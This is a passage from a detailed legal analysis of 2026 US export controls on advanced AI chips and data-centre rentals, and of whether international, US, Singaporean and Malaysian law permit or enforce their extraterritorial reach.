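During that time the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations. When BIS revised the rules for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it acknowledged in the Federal Register that the requirement was still in the text, and explained that it was enforcing it only for the older list of countries and for companies headquartered in restricted ones (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). So anyone who shipped to Singapore without a licence in that period went against the text of the regulations and relied on a policy announcement. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress,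 found that BIS had not completed the notices required for the non-enforcement policy, which were due to Congress and the head of that office.

The announcement also left doubt about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips from section 744.23 into the new worldwide requirement. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a seller could argue that the headquarters test no longer applied either, and that the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company could now buy H100s without a licence. BIS rejected this argument in guidance on 31 May 2026, tracing the test to November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Mondaq (2026) advised exporters that they could not rely on a buyer's location in Singapore or Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear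 how many chips had been exported in the intervening year.

BIS did not try to undo those sales. Data centres did not have to switch the chips off, and Baker McKenzie reads the guidance as a partial exemption from General Prohibition Ten, which forbids dealing in goods after a known violation. "Good-faith" operators could keep storing and servicing the equipment, though BIS did not define the term. The exemption strongly suggests that BIS accepted that a reasonable buyer could have misread its position.

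### Licences for five more countries

BIS released the replacement rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once and invites comments afterwards, here until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order replaced the term AI. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

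The rule formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement, keeps the older list of countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that they present an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The licence requirement for these countries covers shipments to them and transfers within them. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

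BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A Malaysian company's chance of getting servers therefore depends partly on what the Malaysian government does.

The licence requirement does not apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month, giving the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS therefore learns about these chips only after they have shipped. Under this rule, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor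 there has to apply for one.

For everyone else, sending H100 servers to a Singapore distributor without a licence is now a violation in itself, so BIS no longer has to find out where they went next. Criminal charges still require wilfulness. When a supplier applies for a licence, the buyer's statement about the end user goes to BIS, so a lie in it is a false statement to the US government.

A licence requirement does not stop a determined buyer from lying, and traders can move to countries that are not listed. India and the Philippines were on neither the 2023 list nor the new one, so an ordinary buyer there can still receive the same servers without a licence.

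BIS also wrote that it would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences for them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be placed on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. BIS did not define "tolerate", so it is unclear whether the warning applies to governments that do not punish breaches of US rules because their own law gives them no ground to.

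### The United Arab Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, as Holland & Knight notes, though BIS's own summary names only the five countries. This requirement is not new. The UAE was on the 2023 list because BIS had placed it in Country Group D:4, which concerns missile technology. In July 2026 BIS moved it to A:5, a group of close partners that the chip licence requirement does not cover, but kept the requirement for the UAE by name. That requirement rested partly on worldwide text that the November rule repealed, so the UAE needed its own provision.

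American companies have narrower licence exceptions in the UAE than in Singapore or Malaysia. UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, and so can companies on a published list, which includes some American AI companies and two based in the UAE. The two UAE companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list. In Malaysia, any company headquartered in the United States qualifies if its supplier files monthly reports.

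### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy chips can rent them, and the new section 744.24 is aimed at that. It requires a licence to send advanced computing items to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

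12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre that rents H100s to Chinese companies crosses the threshold at 758 chips. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, which together draw about a megawatt. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough to cross it. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

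The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, not the data centre's total. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese bank and 300 to a Chinese carmaker provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the threshold. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so if the data centre shares its workload with a second site that rents another 100 to Chinese companies, the total rises to about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold.

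According to Holland & Knight, BIS also intends the restriction to apply when a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and uses them to train AI models for a Chinese company. The seller therefore has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. This reverses the old first leg, under which a seller who knew little about a buyer was usually safe.

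BIS reviews these applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. Data centres can serve "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, without a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement, but this exemption does not cover systems that generate content. American operators are not exempt, so the American company in Johor that received its chips without a licence needs one before it can rent 758 of them to a Chinese customer. The section does not cover the same rental from a data centre in Ohio, as National Law Review notes, because the chips never left the United States.

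A third part of the rule concerns chips that companies from restricted countries design and have made elsewhere. BIS removed some of the methods, such as certifying the number of transistors, that factories could use to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs to the strictest control class. The change applies to designers from the countries on the older list and the five new ones, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer.

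### When the use changes later

A data centre with no Chinese customers when its chips arrive may take some on a year later. BIS treats this change of end use as an in-country transfer. Once the Chinese customers' share passes 12 million TPP, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator without one can therefore commit a violation by signing a contract, without moving any goods that customs could detect.

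Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients in writing about the remote-access rule in the circumstances set out in section 744.24(e), according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The warning will also help prosecutors, since an operator who has received it can hardly claim not to have known the rule.

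Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual because it would restrict the operator's future deliveries rather than penalise it for breaking the law. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. A Malaysian operator that ignores the deadline may therefore have a reasonable legal argument but still be unable to buy more Nvidia servers.

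### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that rented computing is outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Wiley, a Washington law firm, concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from serving Chinese customers remotely before the new rule.

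BIS now says that these shipments sometimes needed a licence before November 2026. It reads the 2023 headquarters test to mean that a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company paid for it or rents more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS described the new section as a "logical extension" of this control.

The old control, as BIS reads it, and the new one overlap only in part, because one depends on a share and the other on an amount. In these invented cases every chip is an H100, the data centre is in Thailand, and the supplier knows about the customers when it ships:

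| Chips in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 test | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 (80%, 6.3 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 2,000 (10%, 31.7 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 (75%, 23.7 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

BIS's reading has some merit. The 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service, while the 2023 test concerns the sale of the chips. A supplier who builds a data centre in Johor for one Chinese tenant is selling hardware, and it is fairly natural to say the hardware is for the tenant.

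The history counts against BIS's position. BIS did not withdraw its earlier advice when it introduced the test. In May 2025 it warned that foreign parties who trained AI models for Chinese companies might go on the Entity List if the models could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no export violation occurs", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. When Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in Congress in June 2026, they argued that Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy, as IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). National Law Review mocks BIS's position as retroactive. A supplier who relied on BIS's published advice in 2024 would have a good defence to a criminal charge, which requires a wilful violation. The outcome of a civil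 case would be less certain, and few companies that depend on American chips would want to risk one.

### BIS's authority and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS's power to make the new rule depends on the Export Control Reform Act, which covers movements of items, and a customer who logs in from Shanghai receives no item. BIS therefore attaches the licence to the chip and treats the rental as the chip's end use. This approach has a strong legal basis when the supplier already knows about the Chinese customers at the time of sale, because BIS has long required licences for goods that are harmless in themselves but intended for a forbidden use.

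The argument is weaker once the chips are installed. If a Thai operator replaces a Thai customer with a Chinese one, the operator still owns the servers and rents them out. BIS has to argue that the end use has changed even though, according to its own earlier advice, the new customer has received nothing. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, particularly the requirement that non-American companies hold a licence to provide computing power as such.

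BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the matter by amending the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips in the cloud. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed the change, and a company challenging the rule would certainly argue the same. The support is not conclusive evidence, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

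The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by early December 2026. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The Remote Access Security Act was not included, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress ends in January without passing it.

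## Whether international and US law allow such reach

International law and US law can differ on whether the United States may punish a Malaysian trader for sending a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. US courts apply a clear act of Congress even if it conflicts with international law. Malaysia may then have a grievance against the United States, but the trader cannot use the conflict as a defence in a US court.

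### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules about conduct from the power to enforce them. Congress makes a rule when it declares the trader's shipment a crime, and US agents would be enforcing it if they arrested the trader in Kuala Lumpur or seized the server from a warehouse there.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The Lotus, a French steamer, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When it reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split evenly and found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. But it left states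 wide freedom to apply their laws to people and events abroad, unless a specific rule forbids it.

A government still cannot enforce its laws in another state without that state's consent, as Voetelink (2022) confirms in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*. Without Malaysia's consent, therefore, BIS officers cannot inspect a data centre in Johor and US marshals cannot arrest anyone there.

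States' freedom to make rules about conduct abroad has narrowed since the *Lotus* decision of 1927. Lawyers now generally expect a state to show a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, usually through one of a few accepted grounds. Under this approach, the United States has to find a ground that supports its chip rules, whereas under *Lotus* critics would have to find a rule of international law that forbids them.

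### The accepted grounds, tested on one server

Suppose the trader is a Malaysian company, owned and run by Malaysians, and the server was built in Taiwan with Nvidia chips made there. The company sends it to Shenzhen without a US licence.

Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction, but it does not obviously help here because the server never entered the United States. A state may also regulate an act that begins abroad if an essential part of it takes place at home, as when someone fires a gun across a border. This covers a trader who lies to an American supplier or to BIS, because the lie takes effect in the United States, but not one who buys the server second-hand in Penang and ships it by air without lying to anyone in America.

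Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so the United States can clearly regulate an American sales manager in Singapore. The Malaysian company is not American under any accepted test. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice looked mainly to where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. The United States has sometimes treated foreign companies as American because Americans own or control them, but that theory has never been generally accepted and would not apply here anyway.

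The effects doctrine covers conduct abroad that has direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects at home. According to *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023), US courts developed it in antitrust cases, and a European Union court accepted a version of it for mergers in 1999. A price-fixing cartel in Europe can raise prices in American shops quite quickly, but a server in Shenzhen harms the United States only if someone trains a useful AI model on it, the Chinese military obtains the model, and the military gains something from it. Teter considers the causal chains behind the foreign direct product rule too speculative for this doctrine. That is hard to dispute for one server but less clear for tens of thousands, though the chain has just as many steps.

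The US claim therefore depends mostly on the protective principle, which allows a state to punish foreigners for acts committed entirely abroad that threaten its security or certain basic functions of government. The usual examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and forging its official documents.

The main dispute is over how far the principle extends beyond those examples. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982), a legal protest by the forerunner of the European Union, relied on an older American definition that limited the principle to acts that states with reasonably developed legal systems generally recognise as crimes. Counterfeiting meets that condition, but reexporting a chip without an American licence does not, because most states do not punish it. The current American definition, which Teter quotes, omits the condition and covers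 conduct "directed against the security of the state". Under that wording, the United States has an arguable case if it can show that the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands.

### Whether a chip can be American

US regulations treat an American-made item as subject to US law wherever it goes, which sounds like a claim based on the item's nationality. Orthodox doctrine rejects the idea that goods have a nationality. People and companies have one, as do ships and aircraft, because a state registers them. No state registers chips, and an object has no legal personality that could carry a nationality.

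In 1982 the European Communities stated, "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". They cited a 1953 Hong Kong judgment and a 1966 Antwerp judgment as support for the claim that US jurisdiction ends once American goods have been unloaded in another country. Two old decisions, cited in a document meant to make Washington back down, are thin support, but no international judgment supports the US view.

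The nationality argument is even weaker for most Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States would have to show both that American technology has a nationality and that products made with it share that nationality.

Defenders of the US rules have two replies that avoid the question of nationality. The first is that the United States can attach conditions to American technology because access to it is a privilege. The law professor Dodge accepts much of this in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, since no foreigner has a right to buy American goods or use American banks, and a government that withholds them is acting on its own territory. This is a good answer to complaints about denial orders and the Entity List, in so far as they stop exports from the United States. It does not justify imprisoning the Malaysian trader, because that punishes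 them for what they did with a server already in Malaysia, rather than just refusing to sell them more chips.

The other reply is that buyers agree to the rules. Suppliers write US export conditions into their contracts and ask customers to sign statements about the end user. In 2022 Voetelink thought this was perhaps the best explanation for why allies seldom complained, since foreign buyers are bound by the contracts they signed and only indirectly by US law. The United States used the same reasoning in its 1982 pipeline controls, which covered some foreign companies because they had promised to follow US export rules.

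The European Communities objected that Washington was using private contracts to avoid the limits of international law, and that a company cannot waive its government's right to object. They also pointed out that Congress had passed laws to stop American companies from complying with other countries' boycotts. It is reasonable to hold a distributor to terms it accepted, although a firm that depends on Nvidia may have little choice about signing. But the distributor's consent cannot bind a warehouse owner, freight agent or third buyer who never signed. Breaking an agreement with a supplier is also normally a matter for a civil court.

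### When allies resisted

In 1965 Fruehauf-France, a French company about two-thirds owned by an American firm, had a contract to supply trailers to the French lorry maker Berliet. Berliet planned to send them to China, then under a US embargo, so the US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale. The French directors, led by the company's president, Massardy, went to court, and in *Fruehauf v Massardy* the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract.

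The court based its decision on French company law and did not rule on the limits of US jurisdiction. It found that cancelling the contract would ruin the company's finances and credit and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the American directors were therefore acting against the company's interests. The Treasury then dropped the matter on the ground that Americans no longer controlled the company.

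The larger dispute, in 1982, was over a planned 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The Soviet Union was relying partly on equipment that European firms made with American technology. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned US companies from supplying equipment for the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that Western firms made under licence from American companies (Congressional Research Service, *Soviet Pipeline*, 1982). The new rules also covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even if those companies used no American technology.

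European governments told their companies to ship despite the US rules. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, shipped its compressors on the orders of the French government, and the US Commerce Department barred it from receiving American exports. The European Communities protested, arguing that none of the grounds of jurisdiction applied. They said the security ground did not apply because the United States had issued the rules under its foreign policy powers and had not claimed that its national security was at stake. They also complained that the rules disrupted contracts that were lawful when signed.

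On 17 September 1982, a Dutch court reached a similar result in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American corporation, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor refused to deliver them on the grounds that its American ownership required it to respect the US embargo. The buyer sued in The Hague.

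Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch judge could in some cases give effect to another country's mandatory rules, so the court asked whether international law allowed the United States to make this rule. It held that Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries used the same test. The court also held that the protective principle did not cover an American foreign policy interest of this sort. It could not see how a non-American exporter's sale to Russia of goods that did not originate in the United States would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States. It ordered Sensor to deliver.

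The court limited its finding on effects to goods of non-American origin and left open how it would treat American-made goods. A Taiwanese-made H100 is closer to Sensor's geophones than an American-made chip would be, so the court's reasoning on effects applies to it more directly.

Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. The United States did not concede that the controls had been illegal.

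### What allied silence is worth

The reaction to the chip rules of October 2022 was very different. Dodge points out that China protested, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where companies make the chips and the machines, did not. This matters because customary international law comes from what states do and accept as law. In Dodge's view, the origin of technology is not a traditional ground of jurisdiction, and it is unclear whether it amounts to a genuine connection. But it could become a ground of jurisdiction if enough states treat it as one.

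Silence is ambiguous evidence, though, because a government may stay quiet without accepting that Washington has the right to impose the controls. It may agree with the policy, or its companies may need American software. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' export controls, and it could consistently say nothing about whether they are lawful.

It has also become harder for China to argue that no state may apply its export controls abroad, because China now does so itself. Bloomberg Law's *China Sets Precedent by Banning Others From Selling Goods to US* (2024) reported that Beijing had banned companies inside and outside China from selling some Chinese products, and some goods with Chinese parts, to the United States. *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items* likewise describes the new Chinese regulations as providing for enforcement abroad. China can still argue that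 US controls go too far because they can cover goods with no American parts.

### Voetelink's qualified defence

In 2022 Voetelink argued that the protective principle might justify some US export controls but not most of them, because they covered many items that posed no danger to American security. By 2023 Voetelink had examined the foreign direct product rules one by one and concluded that, in general, the principle could justify them. The conclusions differ partly because the later article concentrates on rules that the United States had tied to named security threats. Unlike in 1982, BIS had cited national security every time it extended the rules.

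The argument for the chip rules is that AI helps a state build weapons, plan operations and run its logistics, and that China deliberately removes the barriers between its civilian and military research, so a chip sold to a civilian company there may serve its army. Voetelink admits that this is far from espionage or counterfeiting, and lists the 2022 China rules among those that are hard to reconcile with the protective principle. Voetelink recommends that the United States explain in more detail how each rule protects its security.

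The argument for the Huawei rule is less convincing. It relies on the fear that Huawei's telecoms equipment contains backdoors through which China could spy on American networks. That fear is a good reason to keep Huawei equipment out of those networks, but it does little to justify stopping a factory in Asia from selling Huawei a hard disk drive.

Critics of the chip rules can also point out that in January 2026 BIS began to review exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. If the United States is willing to sell such chips to China, it is harder to describe an unlicensed sale as an attack on its security. Defenders can reply that a licence lets BIS check the buyer and limit the quantity, and smuggling avoids both controls. States control weapons in the same way, selling them to some buyers and prosecuting people who supply others. This reply holds as long as officials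 decide licences on security grounds.

The November 2026 rule on data centres is harder to justify under the protective principle. A Malaysian operator that rents computing power to a Chinese bank and a Chinese carmaker may need a US licence, although the chips stay in Malaysia and neither customer makes weapons. Like the pipeline controls, the rule also applies to some arrangements that predate it.

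### Teter's line between chips and customers

Teter distinguishes rules that list dangerous products from rules that list disfavoured customers. A state can generally decide for itself which goods threaten its security, and international courts are likely to accept its choice. The advanced computing rule is therefore defensible, because it covers specified chips and computers. In Teter's view, the Entity List rules for footnote 1 and footnote 4 companies are not, because they can cover ordinary goods such as an old laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner, which the United States would have put on its control list if they were dangerous.

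Teter does not object to a complete ban on selling useful goods to a missile maker, but complains that the lists now contain hundreds of companies with large civilian businesses and that the Affiliates Rule would extend the lists much further. The rule would cover a half British-owned company whose other half was shared by fifty listed firms, none of which controlled it, but not a company in which one listed firm held 49% and thousands of small shareholders held the rest.

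Teter sees evidence of bad faith in the Trump administration's decision to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China's agreement to halt its restrictions on rare earths. On this view, a government that believed the rule was necessary for security would not have traded it away.

Both points have answers. Any ownership threshold produces odd results near the line, and a foreign seller can apply a 50% test more easily than it can investigate who really controls a customer. Rare earths also go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so a deal to obtain them is not purely commercial, and governments have long bargained over security measures. The objection to the range of products is harder to answer. Banning all sales to a company makes sense if it is likely to put anything it gets to military use, but BIS would have to show that for each company, and Huawei also makes phones for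 the general public.

The dispute over the Entity List matters little for AI chips. Even if a court accepted all of Teter's argument, the Malaysian trader would still be liable, because the server falls under the advanced computing rule, which depends on the product.

### Challenges in American courts

A foreigner charged in the United States might first invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality. American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption is an obstacle to some charges. Dodge notes that the federal appeals court in New York requires a "core component" of a wire or bank fraud to take place in the United States, so prosecutors cannot charge a trader with fraud merely for lying to a supplier in Taiwan.

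The presumption against extraterritoriality is little help against a charge under the Export Control Reform Act, which expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers by foreign persons. *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a 1983 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, found the US grounds under international law "generally unsupportable" but accepted that Congress had clearly meant that earlier statute to apply abroad. In 1987 a federal court in New York upheld the use of the Arms Export Control Act abroad in *United States v. Evans*, which concerned a plan to resell American weapons to Iran.

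Teter therefore relies on a different principle, the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 Supreme Court case. If a statute has two possible meanings and one would violate international law, a court should choose the other. The 2018 Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Teter takes to mean jurisdiction that the United States already has under international law. On this reading, BIS cannot create jurisdiction over a foreign laptop by adding a footnote to a list. The Act also states that unilateral controls should protect specific national security and foreign policy interests.

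This reading of the text is respectable, but a judge would have to be confident that the rule breaks international law to adopt it. Scholars disagree about whether the chip rules do, and even Teter thinks those rules are defensible. A judge could reasonably conclude that there is no clear conflict with international law and that the canon therefore does not apply. The argument is much stronger for an ordinary laptop.

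The case closest to a chip trader's position is *United States v. Zarrab*. Reza Zarrab, a gold trader with Turkish and Iranian citizenship, was living in Turkey when he helped Iran move money in breach of US sanctions. The FBI arrested him in 2016 when he flew to Florida on holiday. He argued that US law did not apply to a foreigner's dealings with foreign companies and banks. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charges because the scheme had caused American banks to process dollar payments and so provide services to Iran from the United States. Zarrab later pleaded guilty and testified against an executive of Halkbank, a Turkish state bank.

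Dodge, writing about the related prosecution of Halkbank, argues that clearing a dollar payment is too slight an effect to justify jurisdiction under international law. Because the sanctions statute has a phrase about US jurisdiction, much like the one in the 2018 Act, Dodge concludes that such prosecutions are unlawful under American law too. The judge in Zarrab's case was not persuaded, which suggests courts may also reject Teter's parallel argument about export controls. The 2018 Act attaches to the goods, so a chip trader who took payment in Malaysian ringgit would not escape it just because no American bank was involved.

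Challenging the rules before facing charges is harder. Congress exempted most of BIS's work under the Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Companies can ask a court to review a civil penalty, but to challenge a rule directly they usually have to show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and specific prohibition in the statute.

FedEx tried this, arguing that BIS could not hold a carrier liable for parcels whose contents it did not know. It lost in 2022, and the appeals court in Washington compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. That year the court also refused to suspend the Entity List entry of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over human rights abuses. Changji Esquel said the Act did not allow listings on that ground, but the court pointed to a clause that lets the Commerce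 Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Teter calls this a poor reading of the statute, but until another court disagrees, the ruling makes a challenge to the foreign direct product rule even less promising.

### Why no court is likely to settle it

Governments could also complain under trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids most restrictions on exports, but it lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including traffic in arms and emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods. It ruled that members may generally define their own security interests,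 but must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security ones.

The chip rules would probably pass such a test more easily than the Affiliates Rule. China filed a WTO complaint about the chip rules in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Even a ruling for China would have little effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so no judges are left to hear appeals, and a losing country can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing.

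The International Court of Justice can hear complaints about violations of sovereignty, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. Washington would have to agree to a case, and it has no reason to. Foreign governments cannot sue the United States in American courts either, unless it waives its immunity. Congress has also barred private parties from suing over breaches of the WTO agreements.

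A judge is therefore most likely to reach the question in an ordinary contract dispute, as in *Sensor*. If a seller in Singapore or Malaysia refused to deliver servers because of US rules, and the buyer sued, a local judge might have to decide how much weight to give those rules. But suppliers have learned from such cases, and their contracts now commonly let them cancel a sale that would break US export law, so a judge can decide for the seller on the contract alone.

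## Why breaking US export law is not in itself a crime elsewhere

Courts in Singapore and Malaysia cannot convict anyone of breaking US export rules, because a criminal conviction requires an offence under the country's own law. Both countries' constitutions forbid punishing a person for an act that "was not punishable by law" at the time, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are not law in either country. A judge there may still have to consider US export rules in a contract dispute between two companies.

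A country can make it a crime at home to break a foreign law. The US Lacey Act, for example, makes it a crime to trade in animals or timber taken in breach of another country's law. Singapore and Malaysia have no equivalent for export controls, so their police cannot arrest a trader merely because a shipment is a felony under US law. This also makes extradition harder, because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

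### Why a US penalty stops at the border

BIS can fine a Malaysian company that never appears to defend itself, but it cannot collect the fine by having a court in Kuala Lumpur seize the company's bank account. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in an 1825 case about a captured slave ship: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

*Huntington v. Attrill* settled what counts as a penal law. Attrill, a director of a New York company, had signed a false certificate about its capital, which made him liable for the company's debts under a New York statute. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment against him in New York and tried to enforce it in Maryland and Ontario. Attrill argued that the statute was penal. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1892, as did the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Canada, in 1893. Both courts asked whether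 the law punished an offence against the state or gave a remedy to a private person, and Huntington was a private person recovering a debt.

A BIS penalty differs from the claim in Huntington because the government imposes it and keeps the money. An American supplier's claim against a customer who broke a promise not to resell servers to China is a private claim like the one in Huntington, and a Singapore court could award damages for it.

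English judges also refuse to enforce foreign tax laws and, according to the leading textbook, other "public" laws. Courts in Singapore and Malaysia inherited this body of law. An English case tested it on an export control. In the 1970s a dealer took a Māori carving out of New Zealand without the required permit, and New Zealand later sued in London to stop its sale. In 1982 the Court of Appeal held that an English court would not enforce a law forfeiting illegally exported goods to the Crown. The House of Lords upheld the result on a narrower ground, that New Zealand had never seized the carving and so did not own it.

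The rule does not stop a state from claiming its own property. In 2007 the Court of Appeal let Iran sue a London gallery for antiquities because Iran claimed to own them. The United States cannot rely on this exception for chips, because it has never owned them.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that involves breaking foreign law. In *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1957), a seller agreed to supply jute bags from India, delivered to Genoa. Both sides knew that the buyer meant to send them on to South Africa and that Indian law banned such exports. When the seller backed out, the House of Lords refused to award the buyer damages because the contract was to break a friendly country's law on its own soil. Chip diversion can also involve a false destination and an intermediate port. But the bags would have left India illegally, while a server that goes from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur and on to Shenzhen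 never touches the United States, so the same reasoning may not apply. A Singapore judge might still have little sympathy for a trader whose Chinese buyer fails to pay. The trader would then lose the money but would not have committed a crime.

### What strategic trade laws cover

Most trading countries control the export, transit and brokering of sensitive goods through a statute often called a strategic trade law. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to control goods that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. Malaysia had particular reason to act because a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2003 investigators intercepted a shipment of those parts on its way to Libya.

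These laws usually combine a list of goods that always need a permit with a catch-all control, which lets authorities require a permit for an unlisted item because of its suspected use or user. The US rules on AI chips go much further, since they also depend on where buyers are headquartered and cover sales within a country and computing services.

Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* makes it an offence to export, tranship or bring in transit any listed goods without a permit. A first offender faces up to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The list closely follows international practice. The version in force since December 2025 combines the 2024 Wassenaar munitions list with the European Union's 2024 dual-use list, according to *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2025), a slide deck by Mohamed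 Feroz of Singapore Customs.

Singapore's catch-all applies when the trader knows or reasonably suspects that goods will be used in connection with a "relevant activity", or when customs officers have told the trader so. The Act defines a relevant activity as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles that can deliver them. The catch-all would cover a sale of servers to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons laboratory, but not a sale to a Chinese internet company or to a Chinese army unit that used the servers to plan troop movements.

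The transit rules are also narrow. Feroz explains that goods passing through Singapore need a permit only if they are on either of two shorter schedules, if they stay in the free trade zone for more than 21 days (air cargo) or 45 days (sea cargo), or if someone suspects a weapons use. Brokering rules, which apply to people who arrange sales between two foreign countries, cover only five categories of military goods and anything meant for a relevant activity. A Singapore firm can therefore arrange the sale of AI servers from Taiwan to Malaysia without a permit under the Act.

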